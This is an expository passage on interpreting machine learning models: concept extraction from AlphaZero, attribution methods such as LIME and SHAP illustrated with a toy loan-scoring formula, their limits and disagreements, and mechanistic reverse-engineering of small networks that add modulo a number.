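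The theorems are correct, but they weaken Anderson's argument less than they seem to. The database sizes they require grow so fast that no actual database comes close for patterns of any real length. The 5,000 false hits are a more practical warning, but repeated testing removes most of them. Flu Trends is a better argument against Anderson. It passed a test on unseen weeks but failed later, when people's searches changed. Without knowing why each search had followed the flu, nobody could predict when it would stop.

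### Getting the new knowledge out

Schut and colleagues tried to extract new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play that it chose with lines that it rejected, on the assumption that some concept accounted for the choice. They then looked for a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer of the network, that solved this problem:

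minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the activations along the chosen line, z⁻ is those along a rejected line, and v · z is the weighted sum. Keeping the total size of the weights small pushes most of them to zero, so v picks out something simple that the chosen line has more of. If AlphaZero was avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

This produces many candidates, most of them useless. To filter them, the researchers used each concept's example positions to teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the concept only if that version got better at new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that they could reconstruct just as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

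Finally, the researchers tested whether four grandmasters could learn the concepts. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the last improvement was a single puzzle, and the four players together went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The result is promising, but it doesn't establish that the grandmasters learned the concepts.

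What the grandmasters may have learned is also hard to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first played it to a more aggressive square, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice possible. Provoking weaknesses this way is an old idea, but the researchers thought AlphaZero combined it with other ideas in a new way, against the usual principles of play. They gave the grandmasters only examples of the concept, without a name or definition.

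A network that predicts whether a molecule will kill bacteria was easier for chemists to interpret, because the explanation could point to a part of the molecule, a concept they already used. Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, tested 39,312 compounds on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained networks on the results and applied them to about 12 million other compounds. For each promising compound, a search algorithm removed atoms step by step to find a small part of the molecule that still received a high score. Molecules that shared such a part formed a candidate class of antibiotics. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found a class that worked against drug-resistant bacteria, including in infected mice. The explanation identified the part of the molecule that the network's score depended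 on, but investigating how the compounds kill bacteria took separate experiments.

In a more recent case from protein biology, Simon and Zou (2025), in *InterPLM*, studied ESM-2, a network trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of the features matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where proteins bind to other molecules. One feature that was active on a short sequence called the Nudix box was also active on a protein whose database entry didn't mention one. Another database confirmed that the protein has a Nudix box. The feature therefore helped fill a gap in a database, but biologists already knew the concept. Any larger discoveries would have to come from other features, which follow consistent patterns but have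 no label yet.

### Evidence from outside the model

In the antibiotic and retina studies, researchers confirmed the finding with measurements that didn't involve the network. The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that this kind of evidence matters more than being able to read the model. On Sullivan's view, understanding is usually limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models. A network that classifies skin cancer from photographs can help doctors understand the disease, because medical research already connects a mole's appearance with cancer. A network that guesses sexual orientation from photographs of faces may be no more opaque, but it gives little understanding because hardly any research connects facial appearance with sexual orientation.

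This fits the retina and X-ray cases well. Researchers learned about the retina by measuring blood vessels, and about the X-rays by examining how hospitals took them. But opacity probably matters more than Sullivan suggests. Research on moles supports the skin cancer network only if the network relies on the mole itself rather than on the ruler that dermatologists sometimes place beside a suspicious one. Finding out which it relies on requires at least a partial explanation of the network.

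Eamon Duede (2023), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, makes a narrower claim that avoids this problem. Scientists often use a network only to decide what to investigate, and they justify the result in some other way. In one of Duede's examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from others, and a method that scores each input's contribution singled out three of those properties. The mathematicians guessed a formula, found counterexamples to it, corrected it and proved the corrected version. The proof is valid whether or not anyone understands the network, and would be valid even if the scores had been misleading.

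Duede's argument doesn't cover cases where the network's output is itself the result. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict from a retinal photograph whether a patient would have a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator. A doctor who receives such a prediction has nothing like a proof to check and can only rely on the network's past accuracy, which in this case was estimated from 150 events among the test patients.

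## Explaining a single decision from inputs and outputs

The scores that the mathematicians used to identify three properties of a knot are called input attributions. Most methods that produce attributions for a single output run the model on chosen inputs, without examining its internals.

A model small enough to check by hand shows what they do. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with

f = 10a + 20b + 30ab

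where a is income and b is savings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant named Omar has a = b = 1, so he scores 60. Half of that comes from 30ab, an interaction that rewards having income and savings together. Omar cannot see the formula, but he can ask for the score of any applicant he cares to invent.

### Fitting a simple formula nearby

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates the model with a simpler one that only has to be accurate near a single input. It first divides the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a picture. It then switches off random selections of parts, runs the model on each altered version and records the outputs. Finally, it fits a weighted sum of a few parts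 to those outputs, counting versions more heavily the more they resemble the original, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

If switching off a variable means setting it to 0, Omar's application has only four versions:

| a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all four versions count equally, the best fit is 25a + 35b − 7.5. It gives Omar 52.5 instead of 60, because no weighted sum of a and b can reproduce an interaction. If a version's importance halves for each variable switched off, the weights on a and b become 30 and 40. Shrinking the neighbourhood further moves them towards 40 and 50. The user has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and nothing in the loan model shows which size is right.

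Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be too nonlinear for any weighted sum to fit, even close to the input, and suggested reporting the quality of the fit along with the weights. The method can also fail because of how the input is divided into parts. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", switching patches on and off will not reveal the reason, since the tint is in all of them.

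### Sharing out the score

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides a model's output among its input variables, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The method adds the variables one at a time and measures how much the output changes with each addition. Each variable's share is the average of its changes over every possible order.

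Suppose again that an absent variable counts as 0. If Omar's income arrives first, it adds 10 points and his savings then add 50. If his savings arrive first, they add 20 and his income then adds 40. Income therefore gets (10 + 40)/2 = 25, and savings get (50 + 20)/2 = 35. These are the Shapley values. For n variables, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of variables that leaves out variable i, |S| is the number of variables in S, and v(S) is the output when only those variables are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i.

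Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one contribution per variable, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output with no variables present. An absent variable gets a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a variable adds at least as much as before to every combination of the others, its contribution does not fall. Lundberg and Lee also found how to weight the altered inputs so that a LIME-style fit returns Shapley values, and used this weighting in a program called KernelSHAP.

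The number of combinations doubles with each added variable and passes a billion at 30, so KernelSHAP tests only a sample of them. A model also can't run with an input missing unless it was trained to handle that, so the program has to fill in a value for each absent variable. Setting absent variables to a middling 0.5 instead of 0 changes Omar's values to 16.25 and 21.25. Together they now explain the 37.5 points between him and a middling applicant.

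KernelSHAP usually replaces omitted features with values from other people's records and averages the model's outputs. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with a retired person's work history. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, cites research showing that dishonest developers can exploit such inputs to make LIME and SHAP give harmless-looking explanations for a biased model.

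### Slopes and near misses

A gradient explanation gives a slope for each input, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the loan model, the slope is 10 + 30b for income and 20 + 30a for savings, so Omar's slopes are 40 and 50. Software normally computes slopes from a network's parameters, but querying the model twice per input gives a good approximation. An image has one slope per pixel, and a program can display the slopes as a heat map.

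A slope can mislead anyone who reads it as a contribution. If the score levelled off above a certain income, a rich applicant's slope would be zero even though income had earned most of the points. A method called Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along the straight line from a baseline input x̄ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt

On the way from (0, 0) to Omar's (1, 1), the slope for income rises steadily from 10 to 40 and the slope for savings from 20 to 50. The averages are 25 and 35, the same as his Shapley values.

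A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as another $3,750 of income for Ines, and contains no scores. Lena, another applicant, has full income but no savings, and the bank refuses her with a score of 10. At her income, every 0.1 of savings adds 5 points, so savings of 0.2 would have raised her score to 20 and got her the loan. If a program can guarantee that this is the nearest successful application to hers, Lena also knows that the bank would refuse any closer application. Most programs use search shortcuts that cannot guarantee this, so she would learn only that one other possible applicant would get the loan.

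### One model, several explanations

Omar could have been told 25 and 35, 30 and 40, 40 and 50, or 16.25 and 21.25 for income and savings. All four answers rank savings above income, but on larger models the rankings differ too.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had seen them give conflicting explanations of the same output. One remembered a refused loan where one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason to approve the loan. The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. For a network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven inputs, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs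 gave the same rank to less than a tenth of the top 11 words.

For images, agreement between methods depended on the size of the parts they scored. LIME and KernelSHAP both scored large patches, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes over noisy copies of an image, scored individual pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

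The methods can disagree even when all of them are correct. For Omar, 25 is the correct average effect of adding income, and 40 is the correct slope. People go wrong when they treat both as answers to the vaguer question of how much income mattered.

LIME and KernelSHAP can also give different scores when run again on the same prediction, since both rely on random samples. Patel measured this using a model that predicts from American census data whether someone earns over $50,000. Patel also rounded each person's age to the middle of an age band before the model received it, using six different sets of bands. This changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of 120 people. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% kept their predicted class while their SHAP score for age changed by more than random sampling would normally explain. Part of that change is legitimate, because the model was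 receiving a different age. For LIME, in four of the six cases, rounding changed the score for age no more than running LIME again did. The order of the variables hardly changed for either method, which suggests that the order is more reliable than the sizes of the scores.

One response has been to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way of training models so that methods agree about them more often. If the bank replaced its formula with g = 25a + 35b, which has no interaction, then LIME, SHAP with absent variables at 0, and the gradient would all give Omar 25 and 35. But this would not help people who wanted to understand the old model. Agreement between methods also doesn't settle which model to explain, since *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that different types of model can receive different SHAP values even when their predictions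 agree.

### Several models, one explanation

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on heat maps by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another. Heat maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the calculation, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. Heat maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark important regions.

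Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels Integrated Gradients marked as counting for and against the output, but the outline of the bird in the picture was still visible, so someone looking at the map might have noticed nothing wrong. The researchers got similar results from networks trained on shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn about the pictures' categories.

Later work has qualified these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the pictures and the task: Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. A failed check may therefore partly reflect the choice of pictures. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that, for some methods, the maps of trained and randomised networks differed on numerical measures even when they looked very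 similar. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, which is a very weak requirement for an explanation.

SHAP can also fail more subtly, as the loan model shows. The formulas f = 10a + 20b + 30ab and g = 25a + 35b both give Omar a score of 60 and Shapley values of 25 and 35. For Lena, who has a = 1 and b = 0, f gives 10 and g gives 25. With a cutoff of 20, a bank using g would lend to her but a bank using f would not. Omar's explanation is exactly correct for both banks, but he cannot tell from it how either would treat Lena, or how it would treat him if he lost his savings.

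Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result guarantees that each model has only one set of Shapley values for Omar, but any number of models can share that set, so the result does not help here.

### When an explanation rules nothing out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turned this problem into a general theorem. Before Omar applies, he has some idea of what kinds of model the bank might be using. His score of 60 rules out every model that would have given him a different score, and the explanation may rule out more. The test for whether it does so usefully takes a random sample of other applicants and lists every combination of scores that the models consistent with Omar's score could give them. The explanation is informative if it has some chance of shortening that list. If it never does, Omar learns nothing from it about how the bank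 treats other people beyond what he could work out from his own score.

By this standard, the Shapley values of 25 and 35 would be slightly informative if income and savings could only be 0 or 1. Given that an applicant with neither scores 0, they imply that someone with only savings scores exactly 10 points more than someone with only income, as in both f (20 and 10) and g (35 and 25). If the variables can also take any value in between, this restricts the model at only two points. A sufficiently complicated model could satisfy that restriction and still give any scores to a random sample of other applicants.

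The theorem for SHAP covers decision trees and the usual version of SHAP, which fills gaps from other records. A decision tree splits applicants into boxes by a series of thresholds and gives everyone in the same box the same score. Omar's Shapley values depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one value with his. A deep enough tree can put each applicant in a sample into a separate tiny box that contains none of those inputs, and then give that box any score. So if Omar knows only that the bank uses a tree, which may be of any depth, his Shapley values are uninformative, even if he also knows that income and savings do not interact.

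Günther and colleagues proved similar results for gradients, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor is a rule such as "income above 0.9 and savings above 0.5", reported with the percentage of matching inputs that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one with a limit on its slope | a function whose slope is limited and cannot change quickly |
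| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor that covers some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a decision tree of limited depth |

The exceptions are explanations that guarantee a decision throughout a whole region. Anchors that always hold and counterfactuals that are certain to be the nearest do this, and both are informative even for very complicated models. For the other kinds, if one explanation is uninformative, so is any finite number of them, provided that, if they are anchors, they do not overlap.

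This standard is strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Training does not pick functions at random, and a bank's model probably treats similar applicants similarly, so Omar's guess about Lena might well be good. But he bases that guess on his beliefs about how the bank's model generally behaves, which the explanation does not supply. The theorem also covers only tables of data, so it leaves open what heat maps or highlighted words can reveal.

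### Which way the output would move

People often use attributions to decide what to change, but a positive attribution for income doesn't mean that more income would raise an applicant's score, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that income makes no difference. This is easiest to see when income is the model's only input. The SHAP value for income is then the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant with an average score gets a value of zero, however steeply the score rises with income. An applicant with an above-average score gets a positive value, even if a little more income would lower the score.

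Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that any method with two properties has this problem. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over some baseline inputs. Second, if the variables do not interact, each gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

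The proof uses the fact that these attributions depend on what the model does far away, at the baseline, as well as near the applicant. For flexible models such as neural networks, one can fix the behaviour near the applicant and then adjust the distant behaviour until the attribution takes any desired value. It follows that a model in which income helps and a model in which income hurts can give the applicant the same attribution. Any rule for telling them apart by attribution will satisfy

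share of "helps" cases identified + share of "hurts" cases identified ≤ 1

where each share is the worst case over all models of that kind. Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2.

A worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, ten for each of eight standard data sets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the input being explained, did much better on some tabular data sets, but every method was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues cite medical researchers who relied on this kind of inference in a study of cancer trials, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect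 on the risk of death.

They recommend the more direct approach of running the model with the input changed. Finding Lena's score under f takes one query. Checking whether small changes to ten inputs could ever matter takes about 20,000 queries in their example, and assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of queries also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this method is impractical for examining every pixel of a photograph. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores can fail even on very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and argues for scoring groups of inputs instead.

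### Running out of queries

LIME and KernelSHAP both work by masking, which means switching parts of an input off and watching the output. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, calculated how much anyone can learn this way from a limited number of queries. They treated each query as a message over a noisy telephone line. If k of an input's d parts matter, then identifying them takes

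log₂(number of ways to choose k parts from d)

bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each query supplies at most some number of bits, C, so the number of queries has to be at least the total divided by C. With fewer than that, the chance of identifying exactly the right parts shrinks towards zero as the problem grows, however clever the analysis.

Suppose that 5% of a picture matters. If a program cuts the picture into 60 patches, identifying the 3 that matter takes about 15 bits. With 10,000 pixels instead, identifying the 500 that matter takes about 2,860 bits. To get that from 800 queries, the program would need more than 3.5 bits from each. Karakaya and Ercetin saw this effect in a simulation with 300 queries, using a model that added up the brightness of an astronaut's face, with some random noise. The heat map highlighted the face when there were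 well under 150 patches, but became useless as the number approached 300.

Practical methods need more queries than the theoretical minimum. In another simulation, only two of twelve inputs mattered. Trying every pair of inputs began to work at about the minimum, while a LIME-style fit needed more queries and a KernelSHAP-style fit needed the most.

The limit is harder to apply to a real model, because C depends on the amount of noise. Most trained models return the same output every time for the same input, but anything in the model that a weighted sum cannot express, such as the loan model's 30ab, has much the same effect as noise. When the researchers simulated strong interactions without any randomness, both kinds of fit kept making errors. Their mathematics treats such errors as random, which is a simplification, so the exact thresholds probably won't hold for real models. The advice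 to use coarse patches when queries are scarce still seems sound.

### Finding bugs and supplying a bound

These methods are still useful to someone who can check what they suggest. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in a Christian newsgroup from posts in an atheist one, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that for one post it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The researchers could confirm the problem by counting, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheist class. The explanation did not have to be informative in the strict sense, because the count was the evidence. If LIME had pointed to the wrong words, a few minutes of counting would have exposed the mistake.

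Günther and colleagues accept such uses in debugging and exploring data, where an occasional false lead does little harm. They worry about people like Omar and Lena, who cannot check an explanation but may rely on it to make plans or, where the law allows, to challenge a decision. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation and not the model. This objection is fair to LIME, whose weighted sum is a substitute for the model, but less fair to exact Shapley values, which are facts about the model, though often not the ones an applicant needs.

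The explanation becomes more useful if the bank also guarantees how simple its model is. Suppose it tells Omar that the score has the form pa + qb + rab, without revealing p, q or r. He can then work out from his Shapley values that p + r/2 = 25 and q + r/2 = 35. Lena's score is p, or 25 − r/2, which could still be anything. If the bank also guaranteed that r lies between −10 and 10, her score would have to be between 20 and 30, and Omar could be certain that she would get the loan. But this bank's r is 30, so the tightest guarantee of this kind that it could honestly give is that r lies between −30 and 30. Lena's score could then be anywhere from 10 to 40, on either side of the cutoff.

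## A small network whose algorithm was recovered

Omar could have used the bank's formula to work out how the bank would treat Lena, which he could not do with his Shapley values. Reverse engineering tries to recover something like that formula. The standard example is a small network that adds numbers on a circular scale, as people do with hours on a clock.

### Adding by turning

Eight hours after seven o'clock, it is three o'clock. On a 12-hour dial, each hour takes up 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, the position of 3. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, because the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 12.

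In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It was a much smaller version of the kind of network behind chatbots. The network converts each input number into a list of 128 values, called an embedding. An attention step combines information from the two numbers, a layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and the network gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, which suggested that it had memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the unseen pairs right as well.

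According to Nanda and colleagues, the finished network works like a set of dials with 113 positions each. On a dial with frequency k, adding 1 turns the hand by k/113 of a full circle. Call that angle ω. The network represents the number a by the coordinates of its point on the circle, cos(ωa) and sin(ωa). It has coordinates rather than angles, so it can't simply add the angles. It has to combine the coordinates using two identities from trigonometry:

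cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb)

On the 12-hour dial, the coordinates of 7 are (−0.87, −0.5) and those of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87). The first identity gives 0 and the second gives 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, so the answer is 3.

The last step gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc)

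The right answer always scores 1. On the 12-hour dial, 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

A single dial is imprecise because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the right answer's neighbours also get high scores. With 113 positions and a frequency of 1, they score 0.998. A frequency of 14 lowers their score to 0.71, but it gives 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn. A dial with frequency 35 gives that answer −0.99. Adding the two dials' scores gives the right answer 2 and the answer off by 8 about 0.01. An answer off by 16 still gets 1.96, but adding a third dial with frequency 52 lowers its total to about 1.3, compared with 3 for the right answer. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

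### Testing the explanation

The first evidence was a regular structure in the weights. A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. When the researchers applied it to the embeddings, they found only six of the 56 possible frequencies at significant strength, and the rest of the network used five of those. The neurons' activations also rose and fell regularly as either input increased. Memorising answers wouldn't be expected to favour a few frequencies, so this counts against the network still relying mainly on memory. But it doesn't show that the waves affect the output, or how the network combines them.

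The weights that turn neuron activations into scores were more informative. They depend almost entirely on ten weighted sums of the activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. For the cosine at frequency 14, the sum came out mainly as

44.6 cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − 43.6 sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

The first identity requires two equal coefficients with opposite signs, and the trained network's coefficients were close to that. Across the ten sums, the identities accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. The neurons therefore do more than pass on the waves for a and b separately.

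The researchers then tried ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger. Deleting everything except the five reduced the original error by 70%, though that error was only 0.00000024. When they removed the ten weighted sums from the neurons' activations, the error rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers the same probability. These results rule out the possibility that the waves are a by-product with no effect on the answer, and the possibility that a memorised table could produce the answers without them.

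An ablation shows that the network needs a frequency but not how the network uses it, so the researchers also replaced parts of the network with formulas. For 433 of the 512 neurons, they substituted a formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. The error rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change. Replacing the final scores with a weighted sum of five cos(ω(a + b − c)) terms cut the error to a fifth. A formula that resembled the activations but missed something the answers depended on would have done worse. Four more networks trained from different random starting points used other frequencies but passed similar tests.

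The explanation also showed that the network was building the rule before its answers to unseen pairs improved. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the error on those pairs barely changed. But when the researchers kept only the five frequencies that the finished network would use, the error was already falling. The network's memorised answers had hidden this improvement.

Even so, the explanation had a gap. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that it describes the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons, but not how the layer computes the outputs. A replacement test can't expose this gap, because a formula with the right outputs passes the test regardless of how the neurons produce them.

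### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them used a different algorithm. The paper calls the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then finds the midpoint between two numbers instead of adding their angles.

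On a 12-hour dial, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint is in the direction of 225°. The midpoint between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, is in the opposite direction, at 45°. Every pair whose answer is 3 has its midpoint on the line through those two directions. Each answer has its own line, surrounded by regions shaped like slices of pizza, and the network has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to.

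This method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The formula for the scores reflects this weakness:

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8, but it would be zero for two numbers exactly opposite each other on the circle, and all the candidates would then score the same. No two of the 59 positions are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not nearly opposite on another.

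Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two algorithms apart. They edited the embeddings so that only one circle remained. Accuracy then fell to zero for certain differences between a and b in the network they had identified as a pizza, but did not depend on that difference in the clock network. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock might have accepted a 75% fit as a rough success.

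Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design. The clock algorithm multiplies coordinates, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. As the researchers made attention stronger, the networks switched suddenly from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks learned neither algorithm, and only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles at all. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

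Two later papers argue that the clock and the pizza are less different than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a network picks out a group of likely answers, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of networks, looking at all the neurons of one frequency together. The inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the pizza's disc of midpoints in both kinds of network, including one of Zhong and colleagues'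 clock networks. The paper concludes that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

This dispute is about the middle of the computation. Nobody denies that many of these networks start from waves at a few frequencies or that they end with scores close to cos(ω(a + b − c)). Nanda and colleagues' tests were strongest on those two points. Their claim to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm now looks too strong, because the explanation of the middle step has needed at least two revisions.

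Yip and colleagues explained part of that step for pizza networks. They showed that the layer of neurons approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. The scores of a whole pizza network fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with 98% of the variation accounted for against 86%, so someone who looked only at the scores would probably pick the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues also explained this mismatch. Most neurons carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, which makes up for the pizza algorithm's weakness on opposite numbers.

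### Proof as a test of understanding

Ablations and replacements test an explanation only on the cases a researcher tries. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test, using the explanation to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Anyone can prove this by running the network on every possible input, without understanding how it works, but that proof is very long. A correct explanation should allow a shorter one.

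They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned a simple algorithm. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so the largest gets most of the weight, and the network then copies what it attended to. The table shows the average results for three kinds of proof.

| Proof | Computer operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
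|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into separate parts | about 34 million | 95% |
| Use the full explanation (best version) | about 2 million | 70% |

The second proof uses the fact that this type of network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simplified versions of it, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The third avoids checking each of these versions separately by using the fact that attention depends almost entirely on how large a number is.

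The guarantee fell to 70% because the explanation doesn't cover small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose a shopkeeper rounds 100 prices to the nearest pound. The total could be off by as much as £50, but it will typically be off by about £3 because most of the errors cancel out. Someone who can't show that they cancel has to allow for the full £50. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's weight matrices separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting proof guaranteed practically nothing. The copying step made the proofs longer instead of weakening the guarantee, because the researchers found no reliable shortcut for it and had to do that part of the calculation in full.

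Yip and colleagues' proof for their pizza network has a similar weakness. It guarantees that the rectangles miss the true area by no more than 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the measured error is 3% to 5%. They say the bound is loose because they don't fully understand how the network spaces its rectangles. That is probably right, but a loose bound doesn't always mean that someone has missed a pattern. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors cancel.

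Proofs can also help to choose between explanations. Two research groups had disagreed about the algorithm used by networks that combine permutations (ways of reordering a list). Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both groups had missed. They used it to write a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. The new explanation may be incomplete for the other 55% of networks, or those networks may work differently.

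### Why it was possible

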